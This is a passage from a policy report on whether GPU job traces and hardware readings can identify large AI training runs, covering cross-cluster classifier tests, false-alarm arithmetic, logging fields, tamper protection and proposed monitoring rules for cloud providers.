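Run time seems to depend more on what a cluster is for than on its age. Acme's trace dates from between PAI's and ASI's, but its median run time is far below both because 93 percent of the jobs on one of Acme's two clusters were short evaluations. The Acme researchers found that jobs got shorter from 2017 to 2023 and suggested faster hardware as one reason. Li and colleagues attribute ASI's five-hour median, which doesn't fit that trend, to long-running services and large-scale training.

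The decline in GPU sharing looks more like a change over time. Li and colleagues attribute it to jobs slowing each other down when they share a GPU, and to generative models often needing so much memory that nothing else fits. The second reason barely applied in 2020. The sharing that remains on ASI comes almost entirely from older kinds of vision and recommendation models.

The variety of GPU types alone can't explain the rise in jobs that name a GPU model, because PAI also offered several types. Li and colleagues think ASI's users match the hardware to the work to control costs. But the two platforms also have different users, so we can't tell from the records how much of the change is due to the passage of time.

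Two narrower comparisons separate the effects better. Acme's two clusters, Seren and Kalos, belonged to the same laboratory, used the same GPU model and ran during the same months, but jobs requested an average of 5.7 GPUs on Seren and 26.8 on Kalos. Most of the difference is probably due to the different work the clusters did, although Kalos also had a faster network and more main memory per server.

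The jobs that run on a given chip can change, even within one cluster. In ASI, users at first avoided the XPU-A chip because generative models ran poorly on it. Around day 120 of the trace, Alibaba released software that made these models run faster, and high-priority jobs then requested 2.5 times as many XPU-A chips. A classifier that had learned which jobs used XPU-A from the first four months would have been out of date in the last two.

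### How a rule fitted to PAI would misread ASI

PAI doesn't label training jobs, so an analyst would have to write a rule to identify them from clues such as long run times and demanding hardware requests. Several reasonable rules would fail on ASI.

Suppose the rule treats unusually long work as training. Ninety percent of PAI instances finished within 4.5 hours, so a 4.5-hour cut-off would select the longest tenth. On ASI, the same cut-off would select more than half of all jobs, including many online services, which run for about as long as training does.

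A rule based on hardware requests would have a similar problem. Some of PAI's most demanding tasks needed whole, high-end GPUs with fast links between them, so an analyst might look for tasks that specify a GPU model and don't share GPUs. At most 6 percent of PAI tasks meet both conditions. On ASI, over 99 percent of jobs specify a GPU model and 85 percent of tasks use whole GPUs, so the rule would select more than four-fifths of the work.

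A rule based on utilization would do little better. The median PAI instance used about 4 percent of a GPU's compute units. Classifying everything above that level as training would mislabel more than half of ASI's online inference, which has a median of 6 percent.

All these rules would flag too much. A rule fitted to ASI could instead flag too little on PAI. For example, a rule that required a whole GPU would miss every PAI training task that shared one.

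### Fitting on one trace and scoring on another

The direct test is to fit a classifier on one trace and score it on another, using only fields that both contain. Acme and ASI are the best pair because both label training and some kind of inference. The test would have five steps:

1. Keep the fields that both traces record, such as GPUs and CPU cores requested, waiting time, run time and time of submission. Convert them to the same units. Leave out user codes, which mean nothing outside their own cluster.
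2. Match the labels. Acme's pretraining and fine-tuning correspond to ASI's training, and Acme's evaluation corresponds to offline inference. Set aside types with no clear counterpart, such as debugging.
3. Fit the classifier on Acme and choose its cut-off there. Don't adjust either after looking at ASI.
4. Score it on ASI and report the errors for each job type. Then add ASI's online inference, which Acme lacks, to see how the classifier handles a type of job it has never met.
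5. Fit a second classifier on part of ASI and score both on the rest of ASI. The difference between them is the cost of moving from one cluster to the other.

Swapping the fitting and scoring traces would show whether the result depends on which trace the classifier is fitted on. Neither direction would show why accuracy fell, because the clusters differ in both year and purpose. Fitting on Seren and scoring on Kalos would hold the year constant, and fitting on ASI's first three months and scoring on its last three would hold the cluster constant.

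Repeated jobs could inflate the scores here, much as random splits may have done in the MIT challenge. The results should therefore include separate scores for new users and, where the files allow it, new programs.

### What earlier tests across clusters found

No published study appears to have tested a training detector in this way on public GPU traces. The closest evidence comes from research on scheduling and failures, which concerns different predictions but shows how well patterns learned from one set of job records apply to another.

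*A Reinforcement Learning Based Backfilling Strategy for HPC Batch Jobs* (2024) describes a test on four traces, two from older CPU supercomputers and two artificial. In backfilling, a scheduler lets smaller jobs run ahead while a large job waits for space. The researchers trained a model on each trace and tried all four models on every trace. They measured slowdown, which is roughly the time from submission to completion divided by the running time, so lower values are better.

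| Tested on | Standard method | Model trained on the same trace | Models trained on the other traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDSC-SP2, 1998 | 292.8 | 142.9 | 187.2 to 216.9 |
| HPC2N, 2002 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 13.0 to 15.3 |
| Lublin-1, artificial | 192.9 | 83.4 | 78.6 to 233.5 |
| Lublin-2, artificial | 163.1 | 120.5 | 139.7 to 179.2 |

Models trained on other traces beat the standard method in 10 of 12 cases, so much of what they had learned applied to the new traces. But in the worst case, the model trained on Lublin-2 did nearly three times as badly on Lublin-1 as the model trained on Lublin-1 itself, even though the same workload generator had produced both traces. Similar origins are therefore not enough to assume that a classifier trained on one trace will work on another.

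Dongare, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads*, report that scheduling models trained on CPU records failed to settle on a stable policy on GPU clusters. They then built a new scheduler and trained and tested it separately on the Philly, Helios and PAI traces. They say it generalizes across workloads, but their results show only that the method can be refitted to each cluster. They did not test whether a model fitted to one cluster works on another.

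Refitting is common. *SafeWall* (2026) fitted its run-time predictor separately on each of four traces. Wang and colleagues also simulated their scheduler on several clusters. Hu and colleagues argue that their Helios method would work on smaller clusters, but that its accuracy depends on the amount of past data and the cluster's characteristics. An operator can refit a classifier if it has its own labelled jobs, but a regulator inspecting an unfamiliar cluster may have none.

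The most useful field can also differ between clusters. *This is why ML-driven cluster scheduling remains widely impractical* (Kuchnik, Park and colleagues, 2019) examines a run-time predictor on three clusters. On Mustang, a US government cluster, using only the user's name and the number of tasks gave the same accuracy as using all the fields. On a Google cluster, the predictor needed a code for the program and its settings. On Bridges, an academic cluster with 4,000 users, removing user names reduced accuracy by only 3 percent.

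A predictor's accuracy can depend heavily on a few users. The ten busiest users submitted 78.9 percent of the jobs on Mustang and 44.9 percent of those on Bridges. When Kuchnik and colleagues removed the 20 busiest users, accuracy fell substantially on both clusters. A detector that relied on such users' habits could fail when they left, even if the hardware and software stayed the same.

*On the diversity of cluster workloads and its impact on research results* (Amvrosiadis, Park and colleagues, 2018) argues more broadly against relying on one trace. More than 450 publications had used the same 29-day Google trace, but Google's jobs requested 3 to 406 times fewer processor cores than jobs on the other clusters it compared. GPU research may be repeating this pattern, since *ATLAS*, a 2026 benchmark, still uses PAI's jobs from 2020.

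A short trace can also hide changes in accuracy over time. On the clusters that Kuchnik and colleagues studied, the average daily error varied by a factor of more than 40. On Mustang, the predictor needed about 850 days of records to match the accuracy it reached with the full five years. An average from a few months could therefore miss both the worst days and any slow decline in accuracy.

In *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) used data from the first five minutes of PAI jobs to predict whether they would fail, training on earlier weeks and testing on later ones. Choosing the best of several older models was not significantly different from always using the newest on PAI, though it was often better on longer records of disk failures. Lyu and colleagues think the PAI trace may be too short for much change to appear, so the result is weak evidence that a PAI classifier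 would stay accurate for years.

A detector that reads hardware sensors is also harder to move, because the new cluster may not have the same sensors. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) applies an existing three-stage fault detector to a new cluster's dataset that has no temperature, fan or power readings, so only the first stage could run. That stage still performed about as well as a detector designed for the dataset, but its cut-offs had been set using labelled examples from the new cluster.

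Rahman and Tajdari's detector performed well on unfamiliar GPU models, but a new cluster would also have new programs, new users and a different mix of work. Lei and colleagues note that academic clusters run more short jobs, debugging and interactive sessions than many commercial ones, so a detector tested at a university could have to classify quite different jobs in a commercial data centre.

### How many flags would be right

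The share of a detector's flags that are correct could change greatly on a new cluster, even if its error rates stayed the same. Rahman and Tajdari measured a recall of 98.9 percent and a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent in the laboratory. The table applies those rates to ASI's 14 million jobs.

| What the detector looks for | Targets | Other jobs | Targets flagged | Other jobs flagged | Flags that are right |
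|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any training job | 2.73 million | 11.27 million | 2.70 million | 345,000 | 89% |
| 50 very large runs | 50 | 14 million | 49 | 428,000 | 1 in 8,700 |
| The same 50, after a size filter leaves 5,000 jobs | 50 | 4,950 | 49 | 151 | 25% |

The first row uses 19.5 percent, the share of ASI's workload that is training. It is unclear from the published chart whether this is a share of jobs or of GPU-hours. If it is a share of GPU-hours, the result could be different. For example, if only 5 percent of jobs were training, about 63 percent of flags would be right.

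The 50 runs and the pool of 5,000 are assumptions that illustrate the effect of rarity. The second row also assumes that the detector can tell a very large training run from an ordinary one. Rahman and Tajdari's detector only recognises training, so it would also flag nearly all of ASI's 2.7 million ordinary training jobs. About one flag in 62,000 would then be for one of the 50 runs.

For half the flags to be correct without a size filter, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 3.5 per million, some 8,700 times lower than the measured rate. Rahman and Tajdari's detector estimates the probability that each window shows training, so an operator can reduce false alarms by raising the cut-off. However, a higher cut-off also misses more training, and no published result suggests that it could reduce false alarms that far.

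The detector's probabilities would need correcting on a new cluster with a different share of training windows. Slightly more than half of the laboratory windows came from training. Suppose the detector gives a window a 90 percent probability of training, which is accurate for that mix. On a cluster where only 19.5 percent of windows came from training, the correct probability for an identical window would be about two-thirds.

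### From laboratory windows to whole jobs

The calculations above also treat the laboratory rates as rates for whole jobs, but those rates apply to 30-second windows. A new window starts every 15 seconds, so a five-hour job contains about 1,200 of them.

If errors were spread evenly, a five-hour job that wasn't training would have about 37 falsely flagged windows. A rule that flagged a job after one flagged window would then flag almost every job on the cluster, while a rule that required half the windows to be flagged would flag almost none of the jobs that weren't training. In practice, errors are probably concentrated in particular programs, so some jobs would be flagged for most of their run and others not at all. The error rate for whole jobs could therefore be well above or below 3.06 percent, and it has to be measured directly.

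The number of test jobs limits how low a false-alarm rate a test can establish. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent jobs, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below roughly 3/n. Rahman and Tajdari made 537 runs that did no training, so even no false alarms in all of them would only show that the rate was below about 0.6 percent. Showing that it was below 3.5 per million would take about 850,000 jobs without a false alarm.

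If ASI's 19.5 percent is a share of jobs, about 11 million of its jobs are not training, which is more than enough for this. But Alibaba would need to supply detailed readings for them, and many are repeats of the same program, which provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated jobs.

### What a size filter changes

A size filter removes jobs too small to matter before the detector runs on the rest. The filter is the main reason the share of correct flags rises from one in 8,700 to one in four. If the detector ran on a pool of 1,000 jobs, about 63 percent of its flags would be correct. With roughly 1,700 jobs, half would be correct.

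The filter also solves the problem of ordinary training jobs, because if it keeps only jobs above the size that interests the regulator, any training job left is a target. The detector then only has to separate training from other work, the task Rahman and Tajdari built it for.

The cluster's capacity limits how many large jobs there can be. ASI's 155,410 GPUs could supply at most about 683 million GPU-hours in six months. If 5,000 jobs passed the filter, the smallest could have used at most about 137,000 GPU-hours. At most 82 jobs could have reached 8.3 million H100 GPU-hours, which roughly corresponds to the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The largest generative-AI job used about a tenth of that amount.

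A filter set at the legal threshold would therefore probably have removed every individual job on ASI. But large training runs are often recorded as many jobs, each of which can fall below the threshold even when the whole run exceeds it, so the filter has to add up related jobs first or use a much lower cut-off.

The detector cannot catch targets that the filter has removed. If the filter kept only 40 of the 50 runs, the detector would catch at most 40, and overall recall would fall from 99 to 79 percent. A low cut-off is therefore safer, although it leaves more jobs to check.

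The false-positive rate may also be higher among the jobs that remain. With small simulations and lightly used services gone, a larger share would be large offline inference jobs and services that span several servers, which are among the hardest to distinguish from training. If the detector wrongly flagged 10 percent of the non-training jobs, it would raise 495 false alarms in the pool of 5,000, and only 9 percent of its flags would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent, half would be correct. The false-positive rate for large jobs therefore matters far more than the average across the cluster.

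### Counting jobs or counting GPU-hours

On Acme's Kalos cluster, pretraining made up 3.2 percent of about 20,000 GPU jobs but used 94.0 percent of the GPU time. If a pretraining detector had the laboratory error rates there, and its errors were unrelated to job size, it could look mediocre when we count jobs but nearly perfect when we count GPU time.

| Counted by | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that is right |
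|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 633 jobs | 592 jobs | 52% |
| GPU time | 93.0% of the cluster's total | 0.2% of the total | 99.8% |

Nearly half the flagged jobs would be mistakes, but those jobs would use almost no computation. The difference between their share of flagged jobs and their share of computation would probably be smaller on a cluster like PAI, where single-GPU jobs used more than 68 percent of the GPU time, compared with less than 2 percent on Acme.

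A regulator needs counts of both jobs and GPU-hours, for different purposes. Legal thresholds depend on computation, so GPU-hours better measure how much relevant activity a detector covers. A detector that found 99 percent of training jobs but missed the largest would be of little use to the regulator, despite its excellent recall by job.

False alarms are better counted by job, or by customer if one investigation can cover several jobs. An inspector may have to ask the same questions about a wrongly flagged job whether it used 10 GPU-hours or 10,000. Counting only GPU-hours would hide most of that work and the number of innocent customers under suspicion.

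A detector can also catch nearly all training GPU-hours and still miss a large run. If training used 19.5 percent of ASI's maximum capacity, a detector that missed 1.1 percent of training GPU-hours would miss about 1.5 million of them, nearly twice the size of the cluster's largest generative-AI job. Those hours could be scattered across thousands of small jobs or concentrated in one large run, so a regulator would also need to know the detector's recall for the largest runs alone, with all the jobs in each run counted together.

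## Writing a monitoring rule that the evidence can support

A regulator who wanted to monitor the largest training runs today would have to use detectors that nobody has tested on such runs. Several groups have proposed monitoring schemes anyway, and some depend much more than others on an accurate classifier.

### What the proposals need from a classifier

Heim and colleagues give the classifier the largest role. They want cloud providers to identify what type of work a large customer is doing and how much computation it uses, then check this against what developers report. In their example, a provider lists the few hardware set-ups it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. It runs known workloads on each one, records the readings and uses them to set cut-offs or train a classifier. When a customer rents one of these set-ups, the provider verifies the customer's identity,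 asks what the hardware is for and checks the answer with the classifier. Staff follow up when the classifier's result is uncertain.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could produce trustworthy records of how much computation they did, which other chips they were connected to and where they were. Encrypted links between chips, for example, could help an owner prove which ones took part in a run. Such a scheme depends mainly on a secure meter, which would be useful even if no classifier worked.

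*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers agreements between rival states that don't trust each other. Each state would declare what it used its AI chips for. Inspectors would check that the declarations were true, and then that they left out no large use of chips. If the declared work explained only 70 percent of the computation the chips appeared to have done, the inspectors would ask about the rest.

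Baker and colleagues suggest six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Inspectors could also re-run parts of a declared training run to check whether they get the same result. The scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months.

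*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 such mechanisms and rates how ready each one is. Workload classification gets the highest rating, "currently deployable", where customers cooperate. Secure operation counters on chips still need research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

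Ansari also warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, so a rule that counted only what looked like training would miss part of the computation. A safer rule would count all of a large customer's computation and let the customer show how much of it was ordinary serving.

### What the 95 percent figure measured

Heim and colleagues support their case for classification partly with the MIT Supercloud result, writing that classifiers reached 95 percent accuracy at "distinguishing AI workloads across ten different model architectures". The quoted phrase is correct if it means telling AI models apart, but a reader could take it to mean telling AI workloads from other workloads. Heim and colleagues add that researchers generated most of the labelled data themselves, probably with more uniform software and datasets than real customers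 use, and on only a few hardware configurations.

Ansari cites Heim and colleagues for the same figure but describes it as accuracy in "identifying AI training", based on readings that include network bandwidth. The MIT test couldn't have measured that accuracy, because Weiss and colleagues used no network readings and all the labelled jobs that Tang and colleagues released were training runs.

The result shows that GPU readings contain a lot of information about which of 26 known models a job is training, at least on one cluster of V100s. Near-copies in the test set may have inflated the accuracy. The result is not evidence that a provider could tell training jobs apart from online services and simulations.

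Rahman and Tajdari, whose detector was 98.2 percent accurate in the laboratory, tested something much closer to what a regulator needs. Their paper appeared two months after Ansari's review, so it can't have contributed to the "currently deployable" rating. Policymakers should probably treat that rating, which relies heavily on the MIT figure, as a judgement about collecting the data rather than about the accuracy of the classifications.

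### What the law requires in late 2026

The duties in the EU and state laws apply to developers, who calculate and report their own training computation. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of checking them. None of the threshold laws requires cloud providers to classify their customers' workloads, and no other jurisdiction appears to require this.

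In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule for cloud providers. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the rule would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training runs. Heim and colleagues read the proposal as also requiring providers to check whether a customer was running a training workload with particular technical properties.

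Providers objected to making that judgement. The i2Coalition, an industry group, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that a provider should be able to rely on what customers certify about their models.

The proposal seems to have gone no further. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, lists it as proposed but not enacted. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* traces it to a 2021 order on cyberattacks and parts of the 2023 order on AI. The Trump administration revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

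A different American rule on cloud computing took effect on 19 November 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using chips remotely in third countries.

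As Morrison Foerster describes it, the licence requirement depends on who the customer is and how much computing it gets, regardless of what the chips compute. Billing records and a check of the customer's ownership could establish both. A rule that depended on whether a job was training would need evidence that providers don't yet have to produce.

### Which fields to log

The simplest fields are also the hardest for a customer to falsify. The table draws mainly on the assessments of Heim and colleagues.

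| Field | What it helps to establish | Do providers have it? | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU model and number | The most computation possible | Yes, for billing | Hardly |
| GPU-hours per customer | The same | Yes, for billing | Hardly |
| Customer's identity | Which accounts belong together | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Power and network traffic | Type of work, and which servers work together | Often | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
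| Activity of compute units and memory | Type of work and actual computation | Sometimes | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Operations counted by number format | Actual computation, and AI or scientific work | Rarely | Yes, at a moderate cost |
| Changes to a model's parameters in memory | Training or inference | No, nobody can yet observe this from outside | With difficulty |

A rule should require at least the GPU model and the GPU-hours for each customer. Together they set an upper limit on each customer's computation. The last row would be the most direct evidence of training, but Heim and colleagues say it isn't currently possible to collect.

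The log also needs a way to link the jobs that contribute to one model, because providers can't do this reliably from the scheduler's record. Customers know which jobs belong together, so a rule could require them to use the same run number for every job that contributes to a model, including later fine-tuning. Providers could partly check these numbers with network counters. If two groups of servers exchange heavy traffic for weeks under different run numbers, the provider has a reason to ask why.

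A developer could also move a run from one provider to another before it reaches the threshold at either, so Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total. Suppose a customer held 38,000 H100s, enough to reach the state laws' threshold in 90 days, but gave them up after 30. The customer would have used only a third of the threshold amount, but the provider could see from the rate that it was working at the scale of a covered run.

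Heim and colleagues think that splitting a run among providers is hard in practice. They argue that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computation as the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below a threshold set just above current models. This argument applies only to runs far above the threshold. A run 50 percent above it could be split between two providers, which would have to share records to notice.

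Ansari describes a proposal for warnings when a customer's chip-hours reach set fractions of a threshold. A warning at 10 percent of the state threshold would come at the EU's systemic-risk threshold and give the provider time to ask questions before the run ended.

### How often to take readings

Billing totals need no sampling, so a provider could keep them for everyone. Classification needs more frequent readings, but storing them is feasible. Suppose a provider records the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used, once a second, from 38,000 GPUs for 90 days. At four bytes per reading, they would take up about 11 terabytes before compression. Readings every 20 seconds would take up about half a terabyte but would miss the phases of each training step.

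Much faster readings are impractical for a whole run. The lowest rate that Gargiulo and Kulp tested on their current probe was 38,000 readings a second. At that rate, one sensor per GPU would produce about 45 petabytes over the same run. Such fast readings make more sense for a few minutes on a few machines, when an investigator has a specific question.

A reasonable rule would therefore require billing totals for all customers, readings once a second for customers above a size limit, and more frequent readings only during an investigation. Heim and colleagues expect new algorithms and chips to change how training looks in the readings, so a regulator should be able to update technical requirements, such as the interval between readings, without a new law.

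### Inferring the job type or having it declared

If the provider only infers the job type, the customer doesn't have to declare anything and so can't be caught lying. The classifier's errors also directly affect customers. But if the customer only declares the job type, as i2Coalition preferred, the regulator still has to rely on the developer's word, as it does under present laws.

The evidence better supports a rule that combines customer declarations with sensor readings than one that relies on either alone. A declaration can include facts that no sensor records, such as the run number, the planned amount of computation and the model's purpose, and it gives the provider a specific claim to test. If a customer declares an online service, its GPUs should probably be less busy when demand is low. If they run steadily for six weeks and exchange heavy traffic in regular bursts, the provider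 should look more closely, though a large batch job could produce the same readings.

Auditors should also check a random sample of the declarations that the readings don't contradict. This would show how often the classifier misses false declarations, which auditors can't learn from the flagged ones alone. It would also make lying risky for a developer that could fool the classifier.

### What a flag should trigger

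When the targets are rare, most flags could be wrong, so the first step should be to ask the customer about the job. A customer with an innocent explanation could often confirm it with a training log or a record of user requests. If the customer couldn't do so, the provider or an auditor could take more frequent readings, and then ask to re-run a small part of the work.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers tell the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would keep most false alarms away from the regulator, but it would also give providers a lot of discretion over their own customers. The rule should define reasonable grounds, and auditors should review some of the cases that providers close without reporting.

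No detector yet justifies stopping a job automatically. Providers can easily suspend an account, but a wrong decision could interrupt a hospital's service or a company's main product. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with monitoring tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest safeguards such as requiring several parties to approve any action.

### Who holds the data

A cloud provider is the obvious choice, because it already has most of the records and the regulator would see only the cases that matter. The arrangement is weakest for the largest developers, because many run their own data centres or have close financial ties to their provider. Heim and colleagues note that both sides then gain from a false report, and suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections here. An independent auditor with its own copy of the readings is another option.

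Finding a run split across several providers requires someone to add up their records. Providers may be reluctant to show competitors how much their customers use, and sharing the figures could break competition law. A regulator could instead collect only each large customer's total GPU-hours and rate of use from each provider. This would be enough to find customers whose combined use crossed a threshold, and the detailed readings could stay with the providers.

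### Protecting the readings

Any of these choices fails if the monitored party can change the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can disable the counters, alter their values or send the monitor fake ones. Ansari points out that the existing counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware, its built-in control software.

How serious this is depends on who controls the machine. An ordinary cloud customer controls its own programs but not the system beneath them. A customer that rents a bare server controls all the software on it, so the provider should rely more on power meters and network switches outside the server. A developer with its own data centre controls everything, so a regulator would need evidence from equipment that the developer can't alter.

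O'Gara and colleagues want protection built into the chip, while Baker and colleagues add separate sensors and network taps that both sides have inspected. Baker and colleagues also warn that determined states could probably get around both kinds of device until researchers make substantial progress on them. Ansari argues for a more modest standard, that tampering should leave evidence an inspector can find later. This could deter a company that fears penalties, but is less likely to deter a state that would accept being caught after finishing its model.

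Until better hardware exists, an auditor can compare records that different people control. The GPU readings should agree with the bill, the power drawn by the building and the traffic through the network switches. A developer trying to hide a large run would have to falsify all of these records consistently.

### Objections about privacy and cost

Hardware readings can reveal trade secrets even though they contain no code or training data. Supporters of monitoring often cite the absence of code and data in reply to privacy concerns. But if a classifier can name the model from a minute of GPU readings, a competitor with those readings might learn something about a developer's design. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some of this metadata could expose details of a customer's data.

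A better reply is to limit what providers collect, whom they collect it from and how long they keep it. A size threshold would exempt nearly all customers, including most universities and small companies. Providers could delete the detailed readings once an auditor had accepted the declaration and keep only the totals. O'Gara and colleagues worry that governments could use monitoring hardware for surveillance, which is a reason to write these limits into the rule rather than leave them to the agency that applies it.

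Confidential computing might eventually reduce the conflict. It uses a protected area of a chip to let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as the amount of computation, without revealing the rest. Ansari thinks that, for now, it is better suited to small checks than to confirming a full frontier training run.

Monitoring across borders is harder. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States, and Heim and colleagues expect similar disputes over customer records. They suggest that a provider could report to the government of an allied country where the customer is based.

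The evidence suggests that software monitoring would add little burden. Providers already collect much of the data, and reading the counters once a second doesn't measurably slow a job. The rule would also apply to only a small share of chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips in 2023.

The costs of identity checks, audits and legal advice are more of a concern, because a small provider has fewer customers to spread them over. Heim and colleagues fear that this could strengthen the largest cloud companies, and suggest that public agencies help by setting standards and supporting free tools. Strict rules in one country could also push customers to another. A higher size limit would reduce both problems, but more runs would be missed.

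### A rule about what a system is for

Suppose a law banned general-purpose agents but allowed narrow tools. An agent here is a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision, and a general-purpose agent can do this in many kinds of work. A narrow tool does one job, such as transcribing speech or predicting a protein's shape.

No label in the public traces matches this distinction. ASI's "generative AI" label could cover both an agent that runs a business and a program that only writes product descriptions. Acme's labels describe stages of development, such as pretraining and evaluation. MIT's labels name model designs, and one design can serve many purposes. PAI's application tags come closest to describing a job's purpose, but they cover only a small part of its jobs and date from before such agents were common.

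Better labels wouldn't solve the problem, because the distinction may not show up in hardware measurements. A GPU multiplies matrices in much the same way whether the numbers stand for words or for parts of a protein. The same trained model can be a narrow tool in one product and an agent in another. The difference may lie in ordinary software that lets the model send email, spend money or decide its next step, and may run on a different machine.

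Heim and colleagues list factors that could guide rules on deployment, including access to the outside world and the ability to act with little supervision. An inspector could examine both in the product itself. Outgoing internet traffic might offer a hint, but a chatbot that searches the web would also produce it.

Records can still supply facts that are related to the ban.

| Fact | How it helps | Where it misleads |
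|---|---|---|
| Scale of training | The most capable general-purpose models take a great deal of computation | Some narrow models are large, and a developer can turn an existing model into an agent cheaply |
| Model type | Recommendation and image-recognition models are unlikely to be general-purpose agents | Generative models include both agents and narrow tools |
| Training or serving | It shows whether a company is building a model or running one | An agent and a narrow tool can both run on the same model |

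Scale is the most useful of these because providers can already establish an upper limit on it. A rule based on scale would also exclude most narrow tools, because small models typically have narrow purposes, as Baker and colleagues note. But it would miss agents built on someone else's model. Ansari reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training. Even if the original training took 10^26 operations, a provider that hosted only the fine-tuning would see less than 10^24, a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

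The ban would therefore need two stages. Records of large-scale GPU use would identify the developers that had to declare a model and submit it for examination. Evaluators would then test what the model and the product around it could do, for example by giving a declared customer-service tool unrelated tasks to plan and carry out. A separate duty would have to cover companies that build agents on existing models, because their GPU use might never stand out. Baker and colleagues regard writing technical rules that achieve a policy's aim as a separate unsolved problem, and better monitoring wouldn't solve it.

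### The dataset that operators could release

Even the simpler question of whether a very large job is training lacks the data for a proper test. Only the companies that carry out such runs can supply it. A useful release would contain:

- **Readings from complete runs on thousands of GPUs.** They should include start-up, failures and restarts, at one reading a second, with short periods of much faster readings.
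- **Network counters within and between servers**, which most existing traces lack.
- **Labels for each stage**, such as pretraining, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and evaluation, with one run number for all the jobs that produced a model.
- **The developer's own count of operations**, so that researchers can check estimates from the hardware against it.
- **Large online services and batch inference on the same type of GPU.** Researchers would need these to measure false alarms.

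One company's data wouldn't be enough, because a detector could learn that company's software and habits. The number of separate runs matters more than the number of GPUs. Even if a detector caught all 30 unrelated runs in a test, we could be 95 percent confident only that it would miss fewer than about one in ten similar runs. Few companies could supply 30 runs at the legal thresholds, so companies would probably have to pool their data or include somewhat smaller runs.

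The files for a 90-day run on 38,000 GPUs are a manageable 11 terabytes, about five times the size of the public MIT Supercloud dataset. Secrecy is the greater obstacle, since the readings might identify a developer or reveal its methods. Operators could delay publication until a model was old, or keep the files and let outside researchers send in detectors for testing. Keeping the files protects developers more, but the researchers would have to trust the operator's labels.

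A regulator could start without waiting for companies to volunteer, by running a trial period in which large customers declared their jobs, providers kept the readings and a flag carried no penalty. Each declaration that an auditor confirmed would add a labelled recording from a real customer. The regulator could use these recordings to measure the detector's errors before it led to any sanctions.
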